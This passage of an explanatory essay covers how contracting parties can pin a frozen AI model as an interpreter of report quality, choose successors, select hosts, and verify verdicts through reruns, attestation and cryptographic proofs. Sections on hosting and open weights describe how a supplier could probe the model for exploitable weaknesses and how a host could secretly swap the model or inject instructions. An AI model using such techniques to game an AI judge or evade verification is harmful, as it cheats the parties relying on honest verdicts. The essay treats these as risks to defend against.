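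Waiting is usually the best response to a short gap, because S can judge the backlog when it returns. Deciding who goes without money in the meantime is harder. If the buyer pays nothing until S returns, the supplier must finance 300 reports. If the buyer pays for them all and S later fails 15, the buyer must recover $600. Under a sensible clause, the buyer would pay provisionally and deduct the price of any failed reports from the next month's bill. The clause would also set a limit, perhaps 30 days, after which the companies treat the interruption like a retirement.

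### What an undated reference means after retirement

Suppose the contract had named the model without a version. If a court read the undated reference to include later versions, as Arbel and Hoffman propose, the contract would move to a newer model when the provider retired the old one. The companies would still have an interpreter, but not the one they tested. If the court took the drafting manual's contrary view, the companies would keep the model they tested until the provider retired it, and then they would have no interpreter.

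Parties who state clearly that S is frozen avoid this uncertainty, but they also rule out the obvious replacement, so they need a separate successor clause.

Arbel and Hoffman's sample clause adds the words "or any successor", which leaves open which model counts as the successor. The parties could use the provider's recommendation, but recommendations change. Anthropic once recommended Claude Opus 4.6 as the replacement for Sonnet 3.7 and now recommends Sonnet 5.5. In June 2026, Google recommended Gemini 3.1 Pro for users of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in December it redirected their requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash. After a retirement, the buyer could argue for the stricter of two plausible successors and the supplier for the more lenient one.

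### How human contracts survived the same problem

Arbel and Hoffman cite *Oglebay Norton v. Armco* (1990) as a case in which a court supplied a missing term after the reference a contract relied on disappeared. In 1957, Oglebay Norton agreed to ship iron ore across the Great Lakes for Armco, a steelmaker, at a price tied to a rate published in a trade journal. After several extensions, the contract was due to run until 2010, but the published rate disappeared in the 1980s. The contract then called for the companies to agree on a price, taking into account what other leading carriers charged, but they couldn't agree.

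The Ohio Supreme Court held that the companies had intended to be bound even if their pricing method failed. It upheld the trial court's finding that $6.25 a ton was a reasonable price for the 1986 season. It also upheld an order requiring the companies to negotiate the price for each later season, with a mediator if they could not agree.

A court might enforce the report contract for the same reason. "Free of material errors" still means something without S, just as shipping ore still had a reasonable price without the journal. The two companies should therefore state whether they intend to remain bound if S disappears. Even if a court enforced the contract, its ruling on a few disputed reports would leave thousands undecided, because the contract requires 500 verdicts a month, while Armco and Oglebay Norton needed one price a year. A backup that depends on the parties agreeing on a replacement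 is also weak, because by the time they need it, each will prefer a different one.

The end of LIBOR led to a more systematic solution. LIBOR was a benchmark interest rate based on what large banks said they would pay to borrow from each other. It set the interest on loans and derivatives worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Banks had manipulated it, and the lending it was meant to measure had shrunk. In March 2021, Britain's financial regulator announced that the main dollar versions would end in June 2023.

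Many older contracts provided only for a brief interruption. A common clause required someone to ask several banks for quotes and, if that failed, to keep using the last published rate. This would have turned a variable-rate loan into a fixed-rate loan for the rest of its term. In 2022, Congress passed a law to supply a replacement rate for American contracts that had no workable one.

Most dollar contracts moved to a rate called SOFR, which measures overnight loans secured by US government bonds. Because those loans carry less risk, SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR, and replacing one with the other unadjusted would have moved money from lenders to borrowers. The standard replacement terms therefore added a fixed margin, equal to the median difference between the two rates over the five years before the announcement. For the three-month rate, that margin was 0.26161 percentage points, or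 $26,161 a year on a $10 million loan.

The margin could be calculated fairly because both rates had existed side by side for years. The two companies can compare a successor with S in the same way, but only if they collect S's verdicts before the provider retires it.

### A procedure for choosing a successor

The companies should write the successor clause at signing, when neither knows which of them a later model's interpretation would favor. Nobody seems to have tried such a clause in a real contract between agents, so the steps and limits proposed here are a starting point based on reasoning alone.

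Under the clause, the companies start looking for a successor when the provider announces a retirement date, redirects the name to another model, withdraws a setting that the contract relies on, or leaves S unavailable for more than 30 days. If S still works, it keeps judging reports until the provider shuts it down, so that an announcement alone doesn't change the standard.

The next step is to pick a candidate. Naming a specific model at signing is risky because it may be nearly as old as S. If two companies had pinned GPT-5 in November 2025 and named the new GPT-5.1 as its successor, they would have switched on 11 December 2026 and then lost GPT-5.1 after another 111 days. A better clause sets an order for trying candidates, such as the provider's recommended replacement and then the leading model from a named competitor. It can also require a candidate to have a published retirement date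 after the contract ends, or to be an open-weight model, so the companies can keep a copy.

The companies then test the candidate on reports that S has already judged. The contract already records S's verdicts, so there are 6,000 by the end of month 12. The companies also have to save each complete evidence file, because the candidate must receive exactly the same evidence as S did. They should start saving these files before a retirement notice arrives. Anthropic's minimum notice of 60 days would yield about 1,000 new verdicts, and the 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon about 230. Gemini 3.7 Flash's users had no notice.

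They should add the bad and borderline reports that they used to test S before signing. They can use half of the collection to adjust the candidate's prompt and keep the other half for the final test. If they used all of it for adjustment, they might find a prompt that reproduces the verdicts in the collection but does worse on new reports.

S should judge the whole test set twice. If its two judgments match on 98% of reports, S itself would fail a rule that requires 99% agreement.

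### Why overall agreement is a poor threshold

Suppose S passed 950 of the 1,000 reports in the test set and failed the other 50. The companies try three candidates, and each disagrees with S on 30 reports.

| Candidate | S passed, candidate failed | S failed, candidate passed | Agreement with S | Change in the buyer's monthly payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 15 | 97% | none |
| B | 30 | 0 | 97% | $600 less |
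| C | 0 | 30 | 97% | $600 more |

All three would pass a 97% threshold. But if the provider retires S in month 14, B would cost the supplier $6,000 over the remaining ten months, and C would cost the buyer the same. C also passes 30 of the 50 reports (60%) that S failed. The buyer's loss could grow well beyond $6,000 once the supplier learned which bad reports C accepts.

A high overall score can also hide disagreement about the reports that matter most. If the companies would argue over only 20 of the 1,000 reports, a candidate could reverse S's verdict on all 20 and still score 98% by matching the rest. The clause should therefore set separate thresholds, for example 97% on ordinary reports, 90% on the reports that S failed and 85% on a set of borderline reports. C would then fail because it matches S on only 40% of the reports that S failed.

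The companies also need to check whether the changed verdicts favour one side. If a candidate favoured neither side, 30 changed verdicts would split 21 to 9 or more unevenly only about 4% of the time. The clause could reject any candidate with a split at least that uneven, which would exclude B and C but not A. The same kind of test would reject replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with 4.8 in the Kleros experiment, where 10 of the 11 changed verdicts favoured the platform.

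Even an equal split doesn't prove that a candidate applies S's standard. Candidate A might fail 15 reports because they lack a source and pass 15 with wrong figures. The payments would balance at first, but the supplier could then add sources and stop checking its figures. Somebody should read the 30 reports to check whether the changed verdicts follow a new rule.

If B is the best model available, the companies could adjust the price, as lenders did when LIBOR ended. B passes 92% of reports, compared with 95% for S, so raising the price to $41.30 would keep the supplier's expected income the same. The adjustment works less well for reports than for interest rates, because the supplier can change its reports to suit B and then earn more than before. The higher price also leaves B's stricter standard in place.

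Some contracts will need more than one successor. If each new model only has to match 97% of the previous one's verdicts, the second successor could differ from S on up to 6% of reports and the third on up to 9%. The companies can prevent this by testing every successor against S's original verdicts.

### If no candidate passes

The clause needs a fallback in case every candidate fails. With ten months left, the supplier still has 5,000 reports to deliver, for up to $200,000. The clause could give the companies 30 days to agree on another interpreter. During that time, the buyer could pay for 95% of each month's reports, the share that S used to pass. This payment arrangement can't last long because the supplier would receive the same $19,000 a month however bad its reports were.

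After 30 days, the human who checks 20 random reports a month under the repair clause could take over, and the share of those 20 that passed would set the payment for all 500. Even if 95% of all reports deserved to pass, each month's payment would typically be about $1,000 too high or too low, although these errors would partly cancel out over ten months. The reviewer's reading of "material" would also replace S's. Companies that don't want this could let either side end the contract once the sound reports already delivered have been paid for.

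A company that regrets the deal has a reason to hope every candidate fails if that would let it leave. A buyer that could now get the same reports for $25 might reject each candidate on some pretext so that it can leave. So after the trigger, neither company should be able to choose the test reports, change the thresholds or skip a candidate.

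## Who runs the snapshot and what that party can do

The party that runs S, called the host, receives the evidence file, does the calculation and returns "pass" or "fail". The two companies see only that answer, so even a clause that names every setting binds the host only as far as the companies can check the host's work.

### What a host can do

A host can run a different model under S's name. A commercial host might use a smaller or more heavily rounded model to save money, and a host with a stake in the result might want different verdicts. Suppose the buyer hosts S and replaces it with a model that fails ten more reports a month. The buyer saves $400 a month, or $9,600 over the contract. The supplier couldn't detect the switch from one month's results. If S normally fails 25 of 500 reports, it will fail 35 or more by chance in about 3% of months. After six months, chance would be an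 unlikely explanation, but the supplier might still blame its own work.

Resubmitting 20 old reports each morning would expose a provider that redirects S's name to another model, but it works less well against a host that wants to deceive. The host has seen those reports, so it can run S on them and use the other model for everything else. The supplier could disguise its tests by changing names and dates, but then the edits themselves might change a verdict.

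The host can also change S's input without changing S. For example, an added instruction to treat every missing source as material would make S stricter, but the hash of the weights would still match. A supplier that hosts S could omit the buyer's loan calculation from the file, leaving S without the information that shows why an error matters. The supplier could also run S on a bad report several times and return the verdict it prefers. Recording verdicts doesn't prevent this, because the host decides which run to record. A fixed seed helps only if somebody can check that the host used it.

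A host can refuse or delay a verdict without deceiving anyone. In a typical month the buyer owes $19,000 for 475 sound reports, and a buyer that hosts S can postpone the payment by answering requests late. If the contract counts an unanswered report as failed, that buyer can keep both the reports and the money. If it counts an unanswered report as passed, a supplier that hosts S can withhold verdicts on its worst reports until the time limit expires. To remove the host's advantage, the companies could agree that a report without a verdict after ten days passes if the buyer is the host and fails if the supplier is.

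The host reads everything in the evidence file, including firms' accounts and the buyer's loan calculations. A supplier that hosts S could work out what the reports are worth to the buyer and ask for more than $40 in the next contract. An outside host would see up to 12,000 files, enough to reconstruct much of the buyer's lending. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that an outside service that runs an agent's model receives whatever the agent sends it, however strictly the contract controls the agent's other actions. The same is true of a service that runs the interpreter.

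A host that is hard to replace can raise its price. Suppose it charges 10 cents a verdict at signing and asks for $2 in month seven. The companies would otherwise have to find a successor or pay a human reviewer $40 a report, so they may well accept. Over the remaining 18 months, the host would collect $18,000 instead of $900. The companies could prevent this by fixing the price for the full 24 months, if the host agreed.

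Finally, a host can practise on S without anybody counting the attempts. Choosing the right host isn't enough to prevent practice, though, because anyone who can use S can practise on it. At 10 cents a run, a supplier could make 100,000 attempts for $10,000, far less than it could gain by exploiting a serious weakness. A host could limit practice only if it had the only copy of S and rationed both companies' requests. Rationing would also make it harder for the companies to test S before signing, because testing S and practising on it both require running it.

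### Five hosting arrangements

The table shows who holds each power under five arrangements, without any technical checks on the host.

| Host | Change the model or prompt | Refuse or delay | Read the evidence | Raise the price | Practise unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two companies | That company | That company | That company | That company, if the other pays a share | That company |
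| S's provider | The provider | The provider | The provider | The provider | The provider |
| A neutral third party | The third party | The third party | The third party | The third party | The third party |
| Both companies, with identical copies | Neither, if a referee can rerun S | Neither for long | Both companies | Nobody | Both companies |
| A network of operators | A majority of those chosen for a report | Enough of them to prevent a majority | Everyone chosen for a report | The network, through its rules | Every operator |

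If S is publicly available, both companies can also practise under the other arrangements, but a provider that sells them access could see their requests.

If one of the two companies hosts the snapshot, setup is simple, but the host is also paying or being paid under the contract. A neutral third party has no direct stake in a verdict, and Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using one to host the system that enforces their contracts. But a third party may still have a reason to favour one side. If the buyer uses the same host for similar contracts with 50 suppliers, the host would lose 50 contracts by annoying the buyer but only one by annoying this supplier. The companies can reduce this pressure by paying equal shares of a flat fee and agreeing that neither can dismiss the host alone.

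### Identical copies and how to settle a mismatch

If S is an open-weight model, the companies don't have to rely on a single host. Each downloads the files, checks their hashes against those in the contract and runs S itself. Before either reveals its verdict, each sends the other a hash of its verdict combined with a random number, so that neither can copy the other's answer instead of running S.

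With deterministic software and the same model of chip, the two outputs should be identical. A mismatch means the companies used different inputs or settings, a machine failed, or somebody lied. They should first compare the hashes of everything they gave S, because one of them may have left out a document. If the hashes match, a referee they chose at signing runs S on the same file, and its result counts. The referee doesn't have to judge the report, so any competent operator with a copy of S and the right hardware can do the job.

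A fixed rule for mismatches would be cheaper than a referee but easy to abuse. If a mismatch counted as a fail, the buyer could avoid paying for anything by always answering "fail". If it counted as a pass, the supplier could collect the full $480,000 by always answering "pass". Lying gains nothing when there is a referee. Suppose the referee charges $5 a run, and the company with the wrong answer pays. A buyer that lied about all 475 sound reports in a month would pay $2,375 in fees and still owe $19,000 for the reports.

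Without deterministic software, honestly run copies will sometimes disagree, so charging one company for the referee would punish it for bad luck. If the copies disagreed on 1% of reports, the referee would run S about five times a month, and the companies could split the $25 cost. If one company stops running its copy, the other's verdict could stand after a few days unless the company that stopped asks for the referee.

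If both companies have identical copies, each can practise on its own machines. The supplier gains more from this because it writes the reports. The buyer can use its copy mainly for defence, by searching for weaknesses and invoking the repair clause when it finds one. But it could also look for documents that make S stricter and try to get them into the evidence file.

### A network of operators

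Companies that don't want to run S themselves could use a network of independent operators. The network would choose several operators at random for each report and take the majority's answer. Kleros already chooses its human jurors at random. In their Wolters Kluwer article, Ast, George and Dean compare large panels to the courts of ancient Athens, where hundreds of citizens selected by lot were harder to manipulate than a single judge.

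They recommend panels of different models, which help guard against any one model's mistakes. A network whose operators all run S protects the companies from a dishonest host but not from S's mistakes, which every honest operator will repeat.

Suppose a fifth of the operators in a large network would sell their answers to the supplier. They would form a majority on about 5.8% of random panels of five and about 0.4% of panels of 15. At 500 reports a month, the supplier would control about 29 panels of five, or about two panels of 15. But the larger panel runs S three times as often and shows the buyer's loan calculations to 15 strangers instead of five. A network is therefore better suited to public evidence, such as the news articles that settle a prediction market, than to a company's private files.

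### When the provider has other interests

If the weights are secret, the companies can't keep copies and an independent network can't run S. Every verdict has to come from the provider or a cloud service it has authorised. The provider becomes a third party to the arrangement even though it never agreed to the report contract.

A large provider has little reason to interfere with a $40 verdict, so its wider interests are a more realistic concern. If it also made the model behind the supplier's agent, it would benefit from agents built on its models becoming known for work that passes. S might also favour reports by a closely related model without anyone intending it, because the two learned similar habits in training. The companies can test for this by giving S good and bad reports from agents built on several makers' models. They should repeat the test whenever either company changes its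 agent's model.

A provider can also withdraw access because of a dispute with someone else. This nearly happened to users of Cursor, a coding tool that lets developers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November (*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, 2026).

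OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts. OpenAI's agreement with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the agreement allowed, and said it would not provide future models to Cursor.

The developers who used Cursor had done nothing to cause this. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) quotes Cursor co-founder Michael Truell as saying his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision turned access to models into "a competitive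 instrument" and strengthened Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. OpenAI didn't give competition as a reason, but its customers couldn't check its motives.

In the end, OpenAI didn't cut off access. On 12 November it extended the deadline without setting a new one, according to *OpenAI fait volte-face* on the French technology site Clubic. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* describes stronger protections on how people use the models and their outputs, but neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic says OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind.

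The two companies in the report contract could face the same problem if they reach S only through the buyer's account. If a rival of S's provider acquired the buyer in month ten, the provider might close the account even though both companies had followed its rules. Constantin points out that developers using Cursor could have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool despite the cutoff, through their own accounts at standard prices. The buyer and the supplier can likewise each keep an account with the provider, so that S remains available if one of them loses access.

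An agreement's successor clause should treat a notice that access will end like a retirement notice. OpenAI reached a new agreement with SpaceX 96 days after its notice. Companies that switched models as soon as they heard about the cutoff would have given up an interpreter that stayed available.

### What open weights solve and what they cost

Once the companies have saved an open-weight snapshot, its maker can't take it away or switch its name to a different model. If a host refuses to run it or charges too much, they can move the files to another host. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), a guide for developers, points out that an open model on your own server "never gets retired". The companies should also save the licence, because some licences restrict commercial use.

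Quartz (2026) quotes Reflection AI, which builds open models, as saying that more countries and businesses now recognise the risks of depending only on closed ones. Reflection has an interest in saying so, but the Cursor case makes the concern easy to understand.

Open models are usually somewhat less capable than closed ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that they trail by about four months. This lag matters less for a frozen interpreter than for most other uses, because the companies intend to keep S for 24 months whichever kind they choose. When the contract ended, an open S would be roughly 28 months behind the best closed models, compared with 24 months for a closed S that was the best available at signing. The estimate doesn't measure how well a particular open model judges business reports, but the companies can test that with the old reports they marked before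 signing.

Open weights also help a supplier that wants to manipulate S. A supplier with the weights can calculate how a change in wording affects the score for "pass", so it usually needs far fewer attempts to find a weakness than if it could only submit drafts to a closed model and see the results. It can also test thousands of near-identical reports without a provider noticing. A closed model is only a partial defence, because the supplier can pay for access to it and keep trying.

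For the report contract, two copies of an open model and a referee seem the better choice if an open model does well in the companies' tests. This setup keeps the buyer's evidence between the two companies, and no outsider can end it. A closed model makes more sense if no open model judges the reports well enough, or if neither company can run a model reliably.

### Checking what runs instead of who runs it

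Ciliberto and colleagues claim that anyone can host their system's Airlock program, because the parties "check what runs, not who runs it". The Airlock checks the agents' proofs and holds the money and documents that the parties entrust to it. Its software is open, and before signing, both parties use attestation, a signed statement from secure hardware, to verify that the host is running exactly that software.

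If the companies can check S's environment in this way, and the check covers S's weights and prompt, the host can't substitute another model or add an instruction without being caught. The right hardware can also keep the host from reading the evidence. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest such hardware for an agent whose model runs on somebody else's machine, and it would also work for an interpreter.

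The claim is much weaker for a closed model on its provider's ordinary servers. Attestation could show that the Airlock sent the right question, and the Airlock could confirm that the answer came from the provider, but neither would show which weights produced the answer. Ciliberto and colleagues' scheme requires the provider of an outside service to take responsibility for such conditions and supply evidence that it meets them.

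Attestation doesn't stop a host from refusing to run S. The system guarantees that no action will break the contract, but not that a requested action will ever happen. In the family's travel contract, the agency's agent can't book a hotel while the hotel's rating is pending, and if the trip isn't arranged in time, the Airlock returns the family's 300 euros. A refund would be less fair in the report contract, because the buyer would already have the reports, so a host could help the buyer by doing nothing until the deadline.

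Even the refund depends on the host keeping the Airlock running. For long pauses, Ciliberto and colleagues suggest protections that don't rely on the machine, such as a lease that expires unless the Airlock renews it.

A host that runs the right software can still charge whatever it likes. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that the terms hosts offer will affect who can use the system. They advise parties to record, before signing, who accepts each remaining risk, and they mention deposits and insurance as ways to cover losses. A deposit from the host would help against refusals, because a shared log makes it easy to prove that a request received no verdict. It would do little about private practice with the snapshot, which leaves no trace in the log.

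### Choosing the model is also a contest

Even if the host is honest, somebody has to choose the model it runs. Ast, George and Dean note that parties to commercial arbitration spend much of their money and effort on selecting arbitrators, because different arbitrators reach different results. They expect parties to fight over the choice of model in the same way, with consumer groups objecting to versions that favour the companies that chose them. They also warn that whoever designs a dispute system can make the choice "invisibly", long before any dispute. This could happen if the platform where two agents negotiate sets a default interpreter.

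Ast, George and Dean propose safeguards adapted from arbitration. One is a list of approved models with known characteristics. Two agents could start with seven models from the list and take turns striking one out until one is left. Each agent could exclude the three models it trusted least, though it might not get its favourite. Whoever maintains the list would have some power over the choice. Ast, George and Dean ask who that should be but don't answer.

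They also want the record of each case to identify the model and its version, just as arbitrators disclose their identities and conflicts of interest. The buyer and the supplier would need to know more than this, so they should also disclose who owns the host, how much business each of them gives it, and which companies made the models behind their agents.

Their last proposal would let a party challenge a model whose known leanings create a reasonable suspicion of imbalance. They ask whether large panels might make such challenges unnecessary by averaging out individual models' leanings. Kohli's result suggests otherwise, since nine models were equivalent to only about two independent judges.

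Challenges made before the companies sign are compatible with pinning, because either company can still reject S. Later challenges are harder to justify, because a supplier that had lost several verdicts could object to a leaning in S that it could have tested for before signing. The contract could therefore limit later challenges to facts that the challenger could not have known at signing, such as a new owner of the host. If the challenge succeeds and another host can run S, the companies should change the host and keep S, which removes the conflict of interest without changing the standard they agreed to.

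## What it costs to run the snapshot and check its answers

Over 24 months, the two companies have to pay to store S, keep hardware ready to run it, produce each verdict, and check that the right model produced it. With a closed model, the provider pays for the storage and hardware and recovers the money through its price per call.

### Idle hardware costs more than verdicts

Storage is the smallest cost. A model with 32 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up about 64 gigabytes. If a gigabyte costs 2 cents a month, storing one copy for the whole two-year contract costs about $31. Storing a model with 400 billion weights would cost $384.

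A large open-weight model typically needs a server with about eight GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Rental prices for Nvidia's widely used H100 vary by seller and method of measurement. In mid-October, customers were paying $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported an implied H100 price of $2.95 by 28 November. The cloud company Nebius raised its price to $4.50 in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Amazon charged $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026).

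| H100 price | Per GPU-hour | Eight GPUs, always on for 24 months | Share of the contract's $480,000 | Eight GPUs, one hour a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions, October | $2.74 | $384,038 | 80% | $526 |
| Implied price, 28 November | $2.95 | $413,472 | 86% | $566 |
| Advertised median, October | $3.53 | $494,765 | 103% | $678 |
| Nebius | $4.50 | $630,720 | 131% | $864 |
| Amazon, prepaid | $5.97 | $836,703 | 174% | $1,146 |

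At three of these five prices, a server that is always on costs more than all 12,000 reports. One hour a month gives S 7.2 seconds per report even if it judges them one at a time, and servers normally handle many at once, so the companies would be paying for about 729 idle hours out of every 730.

A smaller model shows the same pattern. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, ran Qwen2.5-32B, an older open-weight model, on a single GPU that rents for $2.50 an hour. The model took 1.86 seconds to read about 4,000 tokens and write a 16-token answer. At that speed, all 12,000 verdicts take 6.2 hours and cost $15.50. If the model writes 512 tokens for each report and handles 32 reports at a time, the verdicts take about eight hours and cost $20. Renting the same GPU continuously for 24 months would cost $43,800.

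If the companies rent by the hour, verdicts have to wait for the next session. Holding one session a week instead of one a month would cost about $2,450 for the eight-GPU server at November's price. The companies might also find no server available when demand surges. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described a run on GPUs in spring 2026. They can reserve time in advance, for example through Amazon's prepaid blocks, but this costs more.

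If the companies buy verdicts from a provider instead, at an assumed 5 cents each, the whole contract costs $600. Buying verdicts only for the 2% of reports in dispute would cut that to $12, but the saving is probably not worth it. Suppose S wrongly fails 1% of sound reports. A buyer that objects to a sound report pays 5 cents for a verdict and has a 1% chance of avoiding a $40 payment, which is worth 40 cents. It would therefore gain by objecting to every report, unless it owed the supplier a dollar or so each time S passed one. The companies would also have 120 verdicts after a year instead of 6,000, and 120 is too few to test a successor to S properly.

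### Sharing a snapshot

If 100 agreements share one always-on server at November's price, the cost per agreement over 24 months is $4,135 instead of $413,472. If 700 share it and each needs about an hour a month, the cost per agreement is $591, only slightly more than renting the server for one hour a month over the same period. A provider's API spreads the cost of idle hardware over its customers in the same way.

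Sharing a server saves money only while other people still want S. The server costs about $17,200 a month, or $172 for each of 100 agreements. If 90 of them end or move to newer models, the cost rises to $1,723 a month for each of the remaining ten. The parties to those agreements may leave too, until the parties to the last one have to pay the full cost. This is one reason a provider might retire an old model that a few customers still need.

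Open weights avoid much of this problem. A cloud company can rent the same GPUs to someone running a different model an hour later, so the two companies share the hardware with other customers even if nobody else uses S. They pay only to load the model at the start of each session and for the time they use. They can't do this with a closed model, because only its provider can decide to load it.

### Why an old snapshot becomes relatively expensive

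New models keep getting cheaper for a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. A November 2025 paper from the research group MIT FutureTech estimated a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

Suppose S costs 5 cents a verdict throughout the contract. If prices fall fivefold each year, a new model of the same quality costs 1 cent a verdict after one year and 0.2 cents after two. If they fall tenfold each year, it costs 0.05 cents after two. After two years, S is therefore 25 to 100 times as expensive as the new model.

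The cost of using S matters little to the two companies, because even a free replacement would save them at most $600 on a $480,000 contract. It matters more to the host, which could use the same GPUs to serve newer models to many more customers, so it may raise the price of S or withdraw it.

A frozen model can become cheaper to run if hardware rents fall, but in 2026 the rent for an H100 rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 in August. These Silicon Data figures appear in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. At $2 an hour, the always-on server would have cost $280,320 over 24 months, about $133,000 less than at November's price.

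Older chips usually lose value as better ones appear, but the investment firm a16z found that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Rents for the chips it tracked were 9% to 143% higher than if the chips had lost value steadily over six years. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) covers a longer period and shows mixed results. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median advertised price for the oldest group of chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60. The mix of sellers and chips in each group changed over that time, so part of the movement may not reflect real price changes.

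Companies that plan to rent for 24 months therefore can't assume the cost will fall. If they need a server running all the time, they should try to fix its price at signing. If they need one hour a month, they would pay only a few hundred dollars more even if rents doubled.

### Whether S needs its original chips

The pinning clause specifies the chip model because exact reproduction can depend on it. Getting the chip is unlikely to be a problem over 24 months, since the A100 is still available to rent six years after its release. Over a 20-year agreement, the chip could become unavailable, and newer chips may not run the old software that S depends on.

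The companies could buy spare chips and save a complete copy of the software, but the spares would eventually fail. They could also move S to new hardware and accept small changes in its output, as long as the verdicts on a set of old reports stay the same. Verdicts on most other reports would then stay the same too, though a borderline verdict could still change.

Another solution is to make S calculate only with whole numbers, which give the same sum in any order as long as the total stays within the range the computer can store. Any chip that does the arithmetic correctly then produces the same answer, however many other users are on the server. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B this way, with fixed rules for every rounding step and for choosing each token.

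The converted model behaves slightly differently from the original. Given the same text from Wikipedia, its top-ranked next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. Two newer models from the same family lost up to 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics after conversion. The companies should therefore convert S before they test it, and pin the converted version. They can then replace the chips and software at any time, as long as the new set-up follows the same rules.

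### Running S again

The simplest way to check a verdict is for someone else to rerun S on the same file. Checking every report this way doubles the computing cost, but each company needs to check only the verdicts that went against it. If the buyer hosts S, the supplier can rerun the 25 or so reports that fail each month, which costs $1.25 at 5 cents a run. If the buyer were secretly failing extra reports, the supplier would find out within the first month.

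Both runs must give identical results, which adds some cost. The 34% slowdown of SGLang's deterministic mode would raise the cost of computing all the verdicts from $15.50 to about $21. According to Bankless, EigenAI limits the number of reruns by accepting each result by default and letting others challenge it for a limited period. After a challenge, independent verifiers run the model again on secure hardware. If the results differ, the original host loses a deposit, part of which pays the challenger and the verifiers.

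Gensyn already uses rerunning to check answers on Delphi, its prediction market. According to Gensyn's *How AI Settlement Works*, an AI model settles every market, and the market's creator chooses between two kinds of model. One kind, called non-verifiable, consists of closed models such as Claude 4.6, which run on their providers' servers and can search the web. Rerunning these models isn't guaranteed to give an identical result, so traders have to trust the provider and the creator.

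Verifiable models run inside Gensyn's software on a local machine. The creator looks up the facts, adds them to the prompt and runs the model. The software produces a receipt with the model's name, the full prompt and a hash of the computation. Anyone can repeat the run and compare hashes.

A matching hash shows that the model processed its input correctly, but the input may be false. Gensyn gives the example of a market on whether oil will exceed $120. If the price is $107 but the creator enters $127, the model will answer "yes" and the hash will still match. The company advises traders to look for creators who have settled all their markets, but a creator can have a perfect settlement rate and still enter wrong facts.

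The two companies face the same choice between a closed model that can look things up and an open model whose runs they can repeat. In the report contract, they can use the open model without trusting one person to supply the facts, because both can inspect the evidence file before S runs. They still need at least one honest party with the weights to read the evidence and rerun S.

### Attestation

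With attestation, nobody has to repeat the work, because secure hardware signs a statement about what the host is running. Modern processors and some AI chips already support this, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes trusted hardware as fast compared with cryptographic proofs. The exact slowdown hardly matters for the report contract, because if attestation made S a fifth slower, it would add about $3 to the $15.50.

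The companies would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, notes that someone could steal the manufacturer's signing keys, find a flaw in the chip's built-in software, or extract secrets by measuring how the chip behaves. Attestation also works only on certain chips. Song says the protocol for GPUs doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, which matters if S's provider uses them.

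### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof lets the companies check a verdict without trusting the host or the chip. The host first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. The host then writes every step of S's calculation as equations in whole numbers and proves they all hold.

Most of those equations are very long sums. A method called sumcheck lets the checker verify a sum without adding it up. In each round, the checker picks a random number and the host replies with a short formula that must be consistent with its previous one. Each round halves the number of terms left, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A host that starts with a false total is extremely unlikely to keep its replies consistent. For steps that aren't sums, the host proves that each input and output appear together in an agreed table. In practice, a hash function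 supplies the random numbers, so the host can produce the whole proof alone and send it afterwards.

These proofs used to be far too slow. Xia and colleagues report that the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one 2,048-token pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, assuming each new token needs its own proof. Newer systems prove a whole answer at once.

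Solberg's system took 92.5 seconds to prove a run of 4,096 tokens on Qwen2.5-32B. This is 50 times as long as producing the answer, but the proof cost only 6.4 cents. Proving all 12,000 verdicts would cost about $770 in total and occupy the GPU for 13 hours a month. Proving only the verdicts on the 240 disputed reports would cost about $15. By comparison, the human reviewer who checks 20 reports a month under the repair clause costs $19,200 over the contract. Price is therefore no longer a good reason to do without proofs, at least for a model of this size.

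Anyone can check one of these proofs in 19 seconds on an ordinary processor core, without the weights. But each proof is about 141 megabytes, so 12,000 take up 1.7 terabytes. Storing each from the month it arrives until the end of the contract would cost about $400, more than storing S itself. Solberg works at MoonMath.ai, which built the system, but the code is public, so others can repeat the measurements.

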